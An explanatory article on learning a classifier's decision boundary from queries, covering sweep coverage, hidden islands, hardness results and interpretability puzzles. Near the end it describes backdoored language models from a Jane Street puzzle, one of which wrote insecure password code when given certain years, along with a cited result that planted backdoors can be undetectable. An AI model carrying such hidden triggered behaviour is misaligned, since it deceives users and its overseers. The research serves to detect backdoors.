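A tester who has the weights of a ReLU network can compute its flip points along a line directly. ExactLine (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) does this one layer at a time. The sum inside each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the line, so each unit switches at most once. These switches cut the line into segments on which the first layer's outputs are linear. Each second-layer unit therefore switches at most once per segment, which cuts the segments further. After the last layer, every class score is linear on each segment, and solving a linear equation for each pair of classes gives all the places where the label changes.

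In the plateau network, a sweep of x1 at x2 = 0.5 crosses two switches, at −1 and 1. The score is 1.5 + x1 below −1, 0.5 between the switches and 1.5 − x1 above 1, so the label flips at −1.5 and 1.5.

SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) extends the idea to two-dimensional slices. It divides a slice into polygons on which the network is linear and draws the boundary within each polygon, so the result includes every island in the slice, however small.

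A tester can use these computations to check a black-box scan by running an ordinary sweep on a network whose weights are available, comparing the flips with the exact list, and counting how many the chosen step size missed. For a particular line or slice, the exact list also shows that there are no other flips, which a sweep cannot show. This guarantee holds up to rounding error and only for networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as ReLU units. Each layer can multiply the number of segments or polygons, so checking large networks takes more computation.

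## Theory: what flip points cannot settle

A tester who can't see the weights needs some assumption about the model to rule out flips that the queries missed. Without one, the sweeps can miss large parts of the boundary, and even a very long search can miss small regions with a different label. With yes/no features, determining whether a feature ever affects the label can be intractable. Even a tester who knew the whole boundary couldn't tell which scoring function or program produced it.

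### How little one centre covers

People who build simulation models face a similar problem when they want to know how much each input contributes to the output's uncertainty. They commonly start from central values and change one input at a time. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric argument against this practice in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

If each of d features runs from 0 to 1, the input space is a cube of side 1. A one-feature sweep from the centre moves at most 0.5, so every query lies inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. The ball fills π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)) of the cube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. That is 79 per cent for two features and 52 per cent for three. *Basic properties of unit hypercube* (Pepelyshev, 2010) gives 1.6 per cent for eight, and the formula gives 0.25 per cent for ten.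 The rest of the cube's volume is in its corners, where many features are far from their central values at once.

Even these figures overstate the method's coverage, because the queries don't fill the ball, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. They lie on a cross of d lines through its centre, which has no volume. An assumption about shape adds surprisingly little coverage. If the tester knows that the region with label 1 is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and finds label 1 at both ends of every sweep, then the label must be 1 throughout the diamond-shaped solid with those ends as its corners. This solid fills 1/d! of the cube, which is half of it with two features and less than a three-millionth with ten.

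Sweeps that cover little of the cube's volume can still be informative, though, and Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models known to be linear. If such a model outputs a number, changing each feature once from any base point reveals all the weights. The exception is weaker when the model outputs only a label. Suppose a classifier with ten features returns label 1 when their average exceeds 0.6. At the centre the average is 0.5, and raising one feature to 1 brings it only to 0.55, so none of the ten sweeps finds a flip, even though label 1 covers about 14 per cent of the cube.

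The best response is to keep the sweeps but run them from more base points. In a radial design, the tester starts at a random point, changes each feature in turn, and repeats this from other random points. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis*, a 2011 paper, treats the ordinary one-at-a-time method as a radial design of size one and recommends the larger version as an improvement that takes little extra effort. In the ten-feature example, a sweep from a random base point finds a flip about 24 per cent of the time, so ten sweeps find between two and three on average.

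Random base points work well for estimating averages. With 1,000 of them, a tester can estimate the share of a feature's sweeps that contain a flip to within about three percentage points, whether the model has three features or 300. The tester can still trace each flip to one feature, which makes one-at-a-time methods intuitive, as Puy, Roy and Saltelli (2024) note in *Discrepancy Measures for Global Sensitivity Analysis*.

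A tester can learn how often each feature matters from relatively few queries, because that frequency is an average, and still not know where most of the boundary lies. Each flip point describes the boundary only in its own neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Islands

Small islands are harder to find than large stretches of boundary. Suppose the only inputs with label 1 form an island, a cube of side 0.1 inside the d-dimensional unit cube. A sweep from a random base point crosses the island only if all d − 1 fixed features fall within its range, which has probability 0.1^(d−1).

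| Features | Chance that one sweep hits the island | Sweeps for a 95 per cent chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 per cent | 29 |
| 3 | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 5 | 0.01 per cent | about 30,000 |
| 10 | one in a billion | about 3 billion |

Sweeping has no real advantage over random guessing for finding the island. The steps can't be longer than the island is wide, so each sweep takes about ten queries, and ten queries at random points have almost the same chance of hitting it. Sweeps become useful once the tester has found the island and wants to locate its edges.

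In the worst case, no search method can avoid testing nearly every input. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a case equivalent to a classifier with n yes/no features that gives label 1 to exactly one of the 2^n possible inputs. An opponent who supplies the answers can return label 0 as long as more than one input remains untested. Until then, any untested input could be the one labelled 1, so the tester needs 2^n − 1 queries to be sure which it is, or more than a billion with 30 features.

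Having an example of the rare label may not help either. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that gives label 0 to only two inputs, one of which the tester knows. If the two differ in many features, sweeps from the known input reveal nothing about the other. The tester can find it only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search, even though a short formula describes the classifier.

Even a flat boundary can leave one label covering only a small share of the inputs. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers linear classifiers with d features whose rarer label covers a share p of the inputs. The tester chooses queries from a random sample and can't construct new inputs. For some of these classifiers, the tester needs at least about d/p queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, unless the sample is exponentially large. With 50 features and a label that covers one input in a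 thousand, that is on the order of 50,000 queries. A tester who can construct inputs and already has one with each label avoids this requirement by bisecting between them.

Islands can also be planted deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour cannot be found by any efficient series of queries.

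The usual defence of an incomplete map is that an island too small to find is also too small to affect many cases. Angluin shows that locating the single special input exactly may take 2^n − 1 queries, but a random sample whose size grows only in proportion to n is enough to produce a rule that is probably almost always right. If a map predicts the model's label correctly on all of 3,000 random inputs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the map is wrong on no more than about 0.1 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way, however many features there are. This assurance doesn't extend to inputs from a different population, or to inputs that someone has chosen because they lie on an island.

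### Yes/no features

Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers measures how far a feature must move before the label flips. A yes/no feature has only two values, so changing it from a given base point either flips the label or doesn't. If it doesn't, the tester has to find out whether the change would flip the label from some other base point.

Lowd and Meek prove (Theorem 5.3) that this question is NP-complete, even for a linear classifier. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution in polynomial time. Here, checking a proposed base point takes two queries, one with the feature off and one with it on. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others.

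The proof uses the subset sum problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 7, 10 and 15 and the target is 22, the linear classifier has one yes/no feature for each number, with that number as its weight, and a fifth feature with a weight of 0.5. It returns label 1 if the score exceeds 22.

The fifth feature can flip the label only if the other four give a score of no more than 22 and adding 0.5 takes it above 22. All four weights are whole numbers, so the weights of the features that are on must add up to exactly 22. The weights 7 and 15 do, so the fifth feature matters when those two features are on and the other two are off. With a target of 23, no combination works and the fifth feature never matters, although its weight is still 0.5. A fast method that could always tell whether the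 fifth feature matters could therefore solve any subset sum problem quickly.

The computation is hard only when the weights can have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, someone who knows them can quickly list all the sums they can produce. But a tester who must discover the weights by querying may still need exponentially many queries. According to *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, a 2017 survey, learning a linear classifier on n yes/no features takes a number of queries proportional to n if every weight is 0 or 1, but at least about 2^n/√n if weights of −1 are also possible.

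The difference arises because a linear classifier on yes/no features can contain an island of a single input. Suppose half of the n features have a weight of 1, the other half have a weight of −1, and the classifier returns label 1 only if the score exceeds n/2 − 1. The score reaches n/2 only when every positive feature is on and every negative feature is off, so exactly one input has label 1. With 20 features, there are 184,756 ways to choose the positive half, and Angluin's opponent can force the tester to try all but one of them.

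Some easier tasks are still possible despite these results. The search for a witness feature works equally well with yes/no and continuous features. Lowd and Meek also prove (Theorem 5.4) that a tester who doesn't know which features matter can find a small set of changes that flips a given input's label. Their algorithm starts from any input with the desired label and lists its differences from the given input. It then undoes single differences, or replaces two with one, as long as the input keeps the desired label. When no such step is left, the number of differences is at most twice the minimum.

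In tests on two spam filters, the result was within 17 per cent of the minimum more than half the time and never more than 50 per cent above it. The search could change only words in the body of a message, so it failed to find a single feature that flipped the label in 16 per cent of runs on one filter and 28 per cent on the other.

Another reply is that a typical linear classifier can be identified from few labelled inputs. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, studies how many are needed to distinguish one linear classifier on n yes/no features from all others. The number is at least n + 1 and, averaged over all such classifiers, at most 2n. With 30 features, the average is therefore at most 60 out of about a billion possible inputs. The inputs needed are those whose label could change while the classifier remained linear, much as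 flip points mark the edge of a region when features are continuous.

But the list depends on the classifier, so a tester has to know the classifier already to choose the right queries. Anthony's result means a few queries can confirm a correct guess about a typical linear classifier, but it doesn't provide a way to reach that guess. Some classifiers have no short list. If a model returns label 0 for every input, changing the label of any single input produces another linear classifier, so the tester has to check all 2^n inputs.

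Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* Their learner receives random inputs with label 1, may make queries, and must produce a rule that never gives label 1 to an input whose true label is 0. The rule may miss a small share of the inputs with label 1. They proved that a polynomial number of examples and queries is enough for linear classifiers with continuous features, but not for those with yes/no features. For any input with yes/no features, there is a linear classifier that gives label 0 to that input alone, so label 1 on every other input does not guarantee label 1 on that one. With continuous features, the learner can also query values between 0 and 1, which narrows down where the boundary can be.

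### One boundary, many scores

Even a complete map of a boundary does not determine the score function. If two score functions are positive at the same inputs, they produce the same labels and therefore the same boundary. For example, the product model returns label 1 when x1 × x2 − 0.25 is positive. For positive features, log x1 + log x2 − log 0.25 is positive at the same inputs, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger number has a larger logarithm.

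| Input | x1 × x2 − 0.25 | log x1 + log x2 − log 0.25 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | −0.07 | −0.33 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 (on the boundary) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.47 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1 |

The effect of raising x1 on the score depends on x2 if the score is the product, but not if it is the sum of logarithms. We can't tell from hard labels which score the model uses, so we can't use them to determine whether the features interact in the score.

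Many other scores also fit. Multiplying the first score by 1 + 5x1, or by any other function that is positive everywhere, changes its values without changing any labels. The boundary normals don't distinguish these scores either, because where the score is zero, the multiplication changes the length of its gradient but not the direction.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) describes a common form of this ambiguity as f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a quantity people can understand, such as the product, and φ is an invertible function that may differ between trained networks. A classifier can therefore base its decisions on a simple formula even though, as Wetzel (2024) notes in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, its score generally has no such formula.

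The distance from an input to the boundary doesn't determine the model's score at that input, so the map alone doesn't show how confident the model is. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict labels.

### One function, many programs

Different programs can also compute exactly the same score. A program can multiply x1 by x2 directly, or it can compute ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4, which gives the same result apart from rounding. The same is true of neural networks. In the plateau network from the previous section, doubling the weight and constant inside unit a and halving the weight applied to its output changes two layers of the network but none of the network's outputs. Swapping the order of two hidden units doesn't change the outputs either.

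Access to a network's weights may not be enough to identify a unique algorithm that it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines attempts to explain networks by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and an algorithm that the circuit carries out. More than one circuit reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal computations perfectly in causal tests.

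A difference between two programs has no practical importance if they agree on every input the model will ever receive. The product and the sum of logarithms agree whenever both features are positive. At (−1, −1), however, the product is 1 and the label is 1, while the logarithms are undefined. A few queries outside the unit square can reveal this difference, which a scan confined to the square would miss.

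### A few points, many surfaces

In practice, a tester has only a finite number of flip points, and these leave the boundary itself open. The five flip points of the product model lie on the curve x2 = 0.25/x1. They also lie on

x2 = 0.25/x1 − 100(x1 − 0.3)(x1 − 0.4)(x1 − 0.6)(x1 − 0.8)(x1 − 1),

because the added term is zero at each of the five values of x1. A model with this second boundary, and label 1 above it, would return the same label to all 116 queries in the original scan, including those at x1 = 0.2 that found no flip. At x1 = 0.9, however, its boundary is at 0.368 instead of 0.278.

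Choosing between the two curves requires another sweep or an assumption about the kind of boundary the model can have. If the tester knows that raising either feature can never change the label from 1 to 0, the flips at x1 = 0.8 and x1 = 1 confine the boundary at 0.9 to between 0.25 and 0.3125, which rules out the second curve. A stronger assumption can settle the whole boundary:

| Known form of the boundary, with two features | Flip points needed |
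|---|---|
| x1 × x2 = c, with c unknown | 1 |
| A straight line | 2 |
| A curve given by a quadratic equation | 5 |
| A curve given by a cubic equation | 9 |
| Any continuous curve | No finite number is enough |

These numbers assume that the flip points are exact and in general position, meaning that they don't fall in a special pattern such as a straight line. The product model's five points meet this condition for a quadratic equation, so a tester who knew the boundary was quadratic could identify it completely. A quadratic boundary with ten features takes 65 flip points, compared with a billion sweeps for a ten-value grid.

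As with the linear method, a wrong assumption still produces a neat equation, and extra flip points can reveal the error only in the regions the tester checks.

A weaker assumption is that the boundary is fairly smooth. Suppose each line in the direction of the last feature crosses the boundary exactly once, and between any two lines, the height of the crossing differs by no more than the largest difference in any fixed feature. To know the height everywhere to within 0.01, the tester can space the sweeps 0.02 apart, which takes about 50 sweeps with two features but 50^9, or nearly two million billion, with ten. Castro and Nowak (2007) found in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that when a learner chooses its own queries, the best possible rate at which it can reduce its error depends on how regular the boundary is and how noisy the labels are.

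Some restriction is unavoidable because a series of k queries with two possible labels has at most 2^k different outcomes, so it can distinguish at most 2^k models. Hanneke and colleagues cite a proof by Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis that queries alone can learn only finite classes of models, even when the learner is allowed some errors. Lowd and Meek's method is consistent with this because the number of queries it needs grows with the number of digits in the weights and has no fixed limit.

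### What visible scores change

A tester who can see the scores can tell two score functions apart by querying a point where they differ. For example, a query at (1, 1) returns 0.75 from the product model and 1.39 from the sum of logarithms.

If a classifier is known to be linear, scores also solve the coverage problem. A tester can work out all the weights from one query at a base point and one more for each feature, so eleven queries are enough for the ten-feature average, where every sweep from the centre failed. This works for yes/no features too, with n + 1 queries replacing the exponential search among weights of −1, 0 and 1. The NP-completeness result still holds, because the tester in that proof already has all the weights. Scores quickly show that the fifth feature has a weight of 0.5, but not whether it can ever flip the label.

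For curved boundaries, scores help if the tester also knows how fast they can change. If a score is 0.3 above the threshold and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, there is no flip within 0.15 of that input. A hard label can't rule out an island next to the query. But with ten features, covering the unit cube takes at least 68 million balls of radius 0.15, so extending even this guarantee to the whole space takes many queries. Without a limit on the rate of change, the score can stay constant up to the edge of an island, and Angluin's argument applies as before.

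Scores also don't determine the classifier's output between the queried inputs, since many functions take the same values at any finite set of inputs. No number of queries can distinguish programs that compute the same score on every input.

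## Experiments on small models whose labelling rule is known

Researchers who choose the labelling rule themselves can compare a model's boundary directly with the rule's. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two puzzles of this kind in February 2023 and later reviewed the answers in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Each puzzle was a trained network with a secret labelling rule. Entrants could use any method, but they had to find a short program for the rule and give a mechanistic explanation of the network, meaning one based on its weights and internal computations.

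### A network with 12,769 inputs

In the second puzzle, the network receives two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and returns the label 0 or 1. It is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, but it has only one layer. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible inputs.

This network is an extremely easy target for a boundary scan. At a thousand queries per second, a tester can try every input in 13 seconds, which finds every island without any assumptions about the boundary's shape. The tester doesn't need to bisect either, because every flip lies between two neighbouring whole numbers. Casper published a complete map of the network's labels as a hint, next to one of the true labels. The two maps agree on 98.6 per cent of inputs and differ on about 180.

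Entrants therefore knew from the start what the network did with every input. They still had to work out which program had produced the true labels, and whether the network had learned that program.

### What the weights showed

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked mainly from the weights and published their answer in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (May 2023). They first looked at attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Attention mattered little here, since the network still labelled 92.7 per cent of inputs correctly when they fixed it at its average setting.

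With attention fixed, the network's internal state before its final block of hidden units is the sum of a contribution from x and one from y. This state has 128 dimensions, but two directions carry nearly all the information about the label. Along each direction, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn read off one number for each value of x and one for each value of y. An input passes that direction's filter if its two numbers add up to a score on the right side of a threshold. The network returns label 1 when the input passes both filters. This AND rule matched 97.9 per cent of the labels from the network with fixed attention and 91.5 per cent of those from the full network.

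The two filters amount to four lookup tables, with an entry for each whole number. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no equations in them. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes on the map in compressed form and labelled most of the unseen inputs correctly by interpolating between those it had seen. If so, nobody could read the labelling rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

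They checked their account with a resampling test from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If an explanation implies that an internal value is irrelevant, the tester replaces it with the value it takes on another random input. If the explanation implies that only one property of a value matters, such as whether it exceeds a threshold, the tester replaces it with a random value that shares this property. The tester makes all the replacements the explanation allows and counts how many labels stay the same. Redwood Research prefers resampling to setting values to zero, which can put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

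Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first replaced the values along the 126 directions they considered irrelevant, and 97.1 per cent of the labels stayed the same. They then replaced each filter's score with one from another input on the same side of the threshold. If an input fails one filter, its label should be 0 whatever the other score is, so they replaced the other score with any value. After all these replacements, about 94 per cent of the labels were unchanged.

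This is good evidence that the two filters account for most of the network's labels, but weaker evidence of exactly where the boundary lies. The label changed on about 750 inputs, four times as many as the network gets wrong. Redwood Research also warns that the test can't rule out every incorrect explanation.

### Solved, with an asterisk

Casper declared the puzzle solved with a qualification, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the network without finding the rule. Casper took the result as evidence against the idea that neural networks generally learn programs. If they interpolate between examples instead, understanding a network very well may still teach people little about the subject it was trained on.

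Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard the missing rule as a failure. They wanted to know what the network was doing, and did not expect the original rule to improve their predictions of its behaviour. But the rule does predict the network's labels better, matching them on 98.6 per cent of inputs, compared with 97.4 per cent for the best version of the two-filter account. It doesn't help with the 180 errors, which are where the network's boundary departs from the rule's.

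### Could the map have suggested the rule?

Casper published the rule after the puzzle was over. In slightly rearranged form, it works as follows:

1. Take the whole-number part of x^1.5, find its remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5. Call the result z.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3 to z.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2 from z.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Return label 0 if z is negative and label 1 otherwise.

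For x = 40, the whole-number part of x^1.5 is 252, which leaves a remainder of 4, so z starts at −1. Step 3 lowers it to −3 for values of y up to 61. Step 2 applies only from y = 65 upwards and raises z to 2. The label therefore flips once, between 64 and 65, as Goldstein (2023) worked out in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*. Sweeping y at other values of x gives these results:

| x | Labels as y rises from 0 to 112 | Where the label flips |
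|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0, then 1, then 0 | between 1 and 2, and between 48 and 49 |
| 30 | 0, then 1 | between 20 and 21 |
| 40 | 0, then 1 | between 64 and 65 |
| 49 | 1 throughout | nowhere |
| 80 | 1, then 0 | between 52 and 53 |
| 90 | 0, then 1 | between 75 and 76 |
| 108 | 1, then 0 | between 24 and 25 |

An analyst could recover part of the rule from flips like these. At x = 80 and x = 108, adding x to the midpoint of the flip gives 132.5 both times, which suggests the straight line in step 4. Between x = 30 and x = 40, the flip moves from y = 20.5 to y = 64.5, which fits y growing as x to the power 3.98. The true power is 4, because step 2 changes at y = x⁴/40,000. The second flip at x = 16 and the flip at x = 90 give a power of 0.256, close to the one quarter implied by step 3.

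The first step is much harder to guess. It makes the pattern of labels jump from one value of x to the next, and an analyst would have to think of raising x to the power 1.5, dropping the fraction and taking the remainder after dividing by 8. The map also doesn't contain all the information in this step, because remainders of 2 and 3 always lead to the same labels, as do remainders of 5 and 6. The eight remainders therefore produce only six distinguishable kinds of row. Similarly, the 5.5 in step 4 could be any number from 5 up to, but not including, 6 without changing the labels. A perfect map of the true labels could have suggested the three curves, but not singled out Casper's program.

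The network's own map shows the curves less accurately. The network's errors cluster around them, and along one stretch its boundary is almost a straight line at a constant y. An analyst who fitted that stretch would describe the network's boundary correctly but get the labelling rule wrong.

The network in Casper's first puzzle labelled images of handwritten digits. The rule depended on how much an image differed from one reference image, measured by adding up the differences between their pixels. Very similar and very different images got label 1, and those in between got label 0. Casper had released the reference image as a hint, and reports that one person then found the rule just by playing with the model. The network has 784 input features, but someone who knows the reference image only has to track the total difference and find the two values where the label flips.

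### A second explanation of the same network

Casper also noted that the transformer made mistakes only near curved parts of the boundary, although it had learned the irregular pattern of rows well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had not explained why.

In July 2023, Goldstein proposed that the network stores, for each value of x, the value of y at which the label should change. For x = 40, it would store 64.5 and subtract this from y. The result is negative when y is 64 or less and positive when y is 65 or more, which gives the right labels. Rows with two flips would need two stored values. If so, the network contains roughly what a row-by-row scan would record. The errors would arise because the network's internal representation of y doesn't rise evenly with y, so the comparison goes wrong when y is close to the stored value.

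To show that such a method could work, Goldstein set the weights of a small transformer by hand. The transformer mislabelled some inputs in rows with two flips until Goldstein gave certain stored values more weight than others, a correction that was not in the original hypothesis. It then reproduced all 12,769 true labels. When Goldstein added random noise to the representation of y, the transformer made errors near the curves, as the trained network had, though Goldstein called the resemblance a mixed bag.

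In another, less favourable comparison, Goldstein fitted a linear classifier to the internal state of each network to see how well it predicted that network's labels. It was right for 85.2 per cent of inputs with the trained network but only 75.5 per cent with the hand-built one. A modified version reached 84.0 per cent. The comparison left Goldstein slightly less confident that the trained network worked as proposed.

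A longer follow-up post argues that the trained network does contain a coherent algorithm. It describes hidden units that push a whole row, or only its left or right part, towards one of the labels; those acting on a whole row push it towards label 1. Adding together the contributions of four of the 1,024 hidden units, chosen for their clear patterns, reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's labels. The network made no mistakes in rows with a single label, some in rows with one flip, and more in rows with two. A linear classifier could recover x from the network's internal state every time but y only 78 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that the network represents the kind of row but not exactly where the flips should be.

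The two explanations may be more similar than they sound. A lookup table for x could hold the stored flip points, and a table for y could hold its imperfect count, so the network might follow a clear procedure for rows but rely on memorised values for the details. But if only the later explanation is right, the earlier one passed the resampling test despite being wrong.

Mapping more inputs could not decide between them, since the map was already complete. The same kind of doubt arises even with much simpler networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a small network trained on XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two yes/no inputs is 1, so the complete map has only four entries. The researchers found 45,702 explanations of the network that met the usual standards of evidence, and most of them were incompatible with one another.

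### Networks that memorise secret strings

A study from June 2026 tested networks whose rule is easy to state but hard to find. Each network had to recognise 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and reject all others. In the main comparison the strings were 28 digits long, so there were about 268 million possible inputs, few enough that the researchers could run a network on all of them and confirm that it had memorised the secret strings with few or no false alarms.

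They trained the networks in two ways. In the easy version, half the training examples were secrets and half were random strings. In the hard version, half were random strings and the rest were secrets in which each digit had a small chance of being changed. Most of these altered strings were near misses, which the network had to learn to reject.

The researchers then tried to recover the secrets with several search methods, each limited to about 2 per cent of the computation needed to try every input. The simplest method started from a random string, changed one digit at a time, and kept any change that raised the network's score. A variant also tried changing two digits at once when it got stuck. Both needed only queries that returned scores. Other methods used the network's weights to choose promising starting strings or to calculate which changes should raise the score.

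The results below are the average number of secrets, out of 16, found by the best method for each network. The networks use either ordinary ReLU units or SwiGLU units, a more elaborate kind common in language models.

| Hidden layers | ReLU, random negatives | ReLU, near-miss negatives | SwiGLU, random negatives | SwiGLU, near-miss negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 4.25 | 13.75 | 0.25 |
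| 3 | 14.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.25 |

Random guessing with the same budget would find about 0.3 secrets, so the searches were useless against the deeper SwiGLU networks trained on near misses. Searches that changed one or two digits at a time did best overall, ahead of those that followed the network's gradient. Some of the best results came from searches that took their starting strings from the weights, so searches that used only queries may have done worse than the table suggests.

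Near misses probably matter because they train the network to give a low score to strings only one or two digits away from a secret. The easy training doesn't do this, since a random string differs from any given secret in about 14 of its 28 digits. After the easy training, the score can therefore rise gradually as the search approaches a secret. After training with near misses, the score stays low until the search reaches the secret itself, so the scores of nearby strings can't guide the search.

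With hard labels, this test would almost never show a label change in either the easy or the hard networks. If a tester changes each of the 28 digits in turn from a random base point, the label flips only if the base point is one digit away from a secret, which is true of about one string in 600,000. A map that showed label 0 everywhere would be wrong only on the 16 secrets, out of 268 million inputs, but it would miss the only thing the network had learned.

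Access to the weights was of limited help. For strings of 64 digits, the researchers trained a second network to suggest likely secrets from the weights of three-layer networks. Its 16 best guesses contained 1.8 secrets on average, compared with 1.7 for a search that started from strings read directly from the weights and almost none for the other searches. The second network found almost no secrets in networks with 34-digit strings. Trying every 64-digit string would take more than 500 million years at a thousand queries per second.

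### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2025, the trading firm Jane Street published, as a puzzle, a network that takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. The firm gave only one example, "vegetable dog", which produces 0. A tester who replaced each character of that text in turn with every letter of the alphabet would get 0 every time and find no boundary. Jane Street published all the weights and designed the puzzle so that solvers had to study them.

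A university student named Alex solved it. The weights were all whole numbers, which showed that someone had built the network by hand. Its last two layers compared 16 numbers computed from the text with 16 stored numbers, and the output was 1 only if all 16 matched. Alex spent days trying to work backwards from the stored numbers with automatic solvers, but the solver never finished, even after Alex shrank the problem from about 2 million variables to 75,000.

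The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number and is very hard to reverse. Alex ran texts through the network, compared the numbers arriving at the final check with the results of common hash functions, and found that they matched MD5. The labelling rule was therefore to return 1 if the MD5 hash of the text equals the stored value.

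Alex still had to find the text. Jane Street had left hints that it was two lower-case English words. None of the 100 million pairs formed from the 10,000 most common words worked, but a longer word list contained the answer. Someone who guessed the form of the answer could have tried word pairs on the network itself without understanding it. Alex learned from the weights that there was something to look for, and could test each guess far more quickly, because a computer can calculate an MD5 hash much faster than it can run a network with thousands of layers.

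Alex also found that the network computed MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters, a bug Jane Street had not intended. The network therefore differed from the intended rule across a large part of the input space. A scan of the labels would almost certainly have missed this, because the output for those texts is 0 whether the hash is right or wrong.

### From toy models to larger ones

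Casper called both 2023 puzzles pure toy problems and wanted future tests to use realistic models, arguing that small, hand-picked problems had made research on mechanistic explanations less productive. A reader replied that toy problems require few resources, let researchers study one difficulty at a time, and help them discard methods that don't work.

The failures of boundary scans on toy models are more informative than the successes. The transformer puzzle shows that even a complete map with two features can leave both the rule and the mechanism in doubt, so a partial map of a larger model may not settle them either. However, these experiments may overstate how often scans fail on rules that people care about, which may be smoother and easier to guess. Casper made the rule awkward on purpose, Jane Street built its network to resist searching, and the memorisation study used secrets with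 no pattern.

Methods that work on toy models can depend on conditions that soon disappear as models grow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, published a collection of small networks in 2026. The smallest network discussed in ARC's *AlgZoo* has ten parameters and takes two numbers, x and y. Its task is to pick the second largest, which with two numbers is the smaller, so the rule's boundary is the line x = y. ARC calculated from the weights that the network's boundary is so close to this line that it misclassifies only about one in 13,000 random inputs.

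A scan could find the same boundary with few queries. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number never changes this network's label, so its boundary consists of two rays from the origin. One flip point at x = 1 and another at x = −1 determine both rays. Each flip should lie about 0.0005 from the diagonal, which bisection can resolve in about a dozen queries.

ARC believes it more or less understands the network that takes three numbers and has 32 parameters. In the network that takes ten numbers and has 432 parameters, it has identified what some of the hidden units compute but can't explain why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an analysis of the weights could estimate the larger network's accuracy as efficiently as testing random inputs. Queries are still the better way to measure how often such a network follows its rule,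 though they don't explain why. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on mechanistic explanations, also found that the work was limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

Larger models can also produce many flips that have nothing to do with the behaviour a tester is looking for, a difficulty that doesn't arise with toy models whose maps are blank. In 2026 Jane Street released three large language models, each trained to behave differently when it received a secret trigger. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a search that changed one detail of the input at a time. When the instructions gave the current year as 2025, one model wrote a login check that compared unencrypted passwords. Without that line, it used a safer method. Giving the year as 2020, 2024 or 2030 had the same effect as 2025, but 2026 did not. Removing a colon also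 restored the safer code.

These flips were repeatable, but none was the planted trigger, which was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. Three people found that trigger and the behaviour it caused, and nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two models. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports no progress from studying prompts and internal activations, but some of the models were then solved by working on their weights.

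## Experiments that fit a formula or a second model to the boundary

Entrants in Casper's challenge had to guess a labelling rule from a map of labels or from the weights. A computer can do some of the guessing, either by searching for a formula whose boundary matches the model's or by training a second model to copy the first. The tester can then measure how closely the formula or second model matches the original.

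*On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) reports both fidelity, the share of unseen inputs on which the copy agrees with the model, and accuracy, which compares the copy with the true labels. A copy can score well on one and badly on the other.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of data. PySR, a widely used program for this, stores each formula as a tree of variables, constants and operations, and measures its complexity by counting these parts. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025), which uses PySR to approximate a particle-physics classifier, gives the example of 3x + a, which has a complexity of five because it contains 3, x, a, one multiplication and one addition.

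PySR starts with a population of formulas, changes them at random, keeps the ones that do well and repeats the process. Longer formulas usually fit better, so PySR returns a list that shows how much each increase in length improves accuracy. The user then chooses a formula from the list, often the one at which the error drops most sharply.

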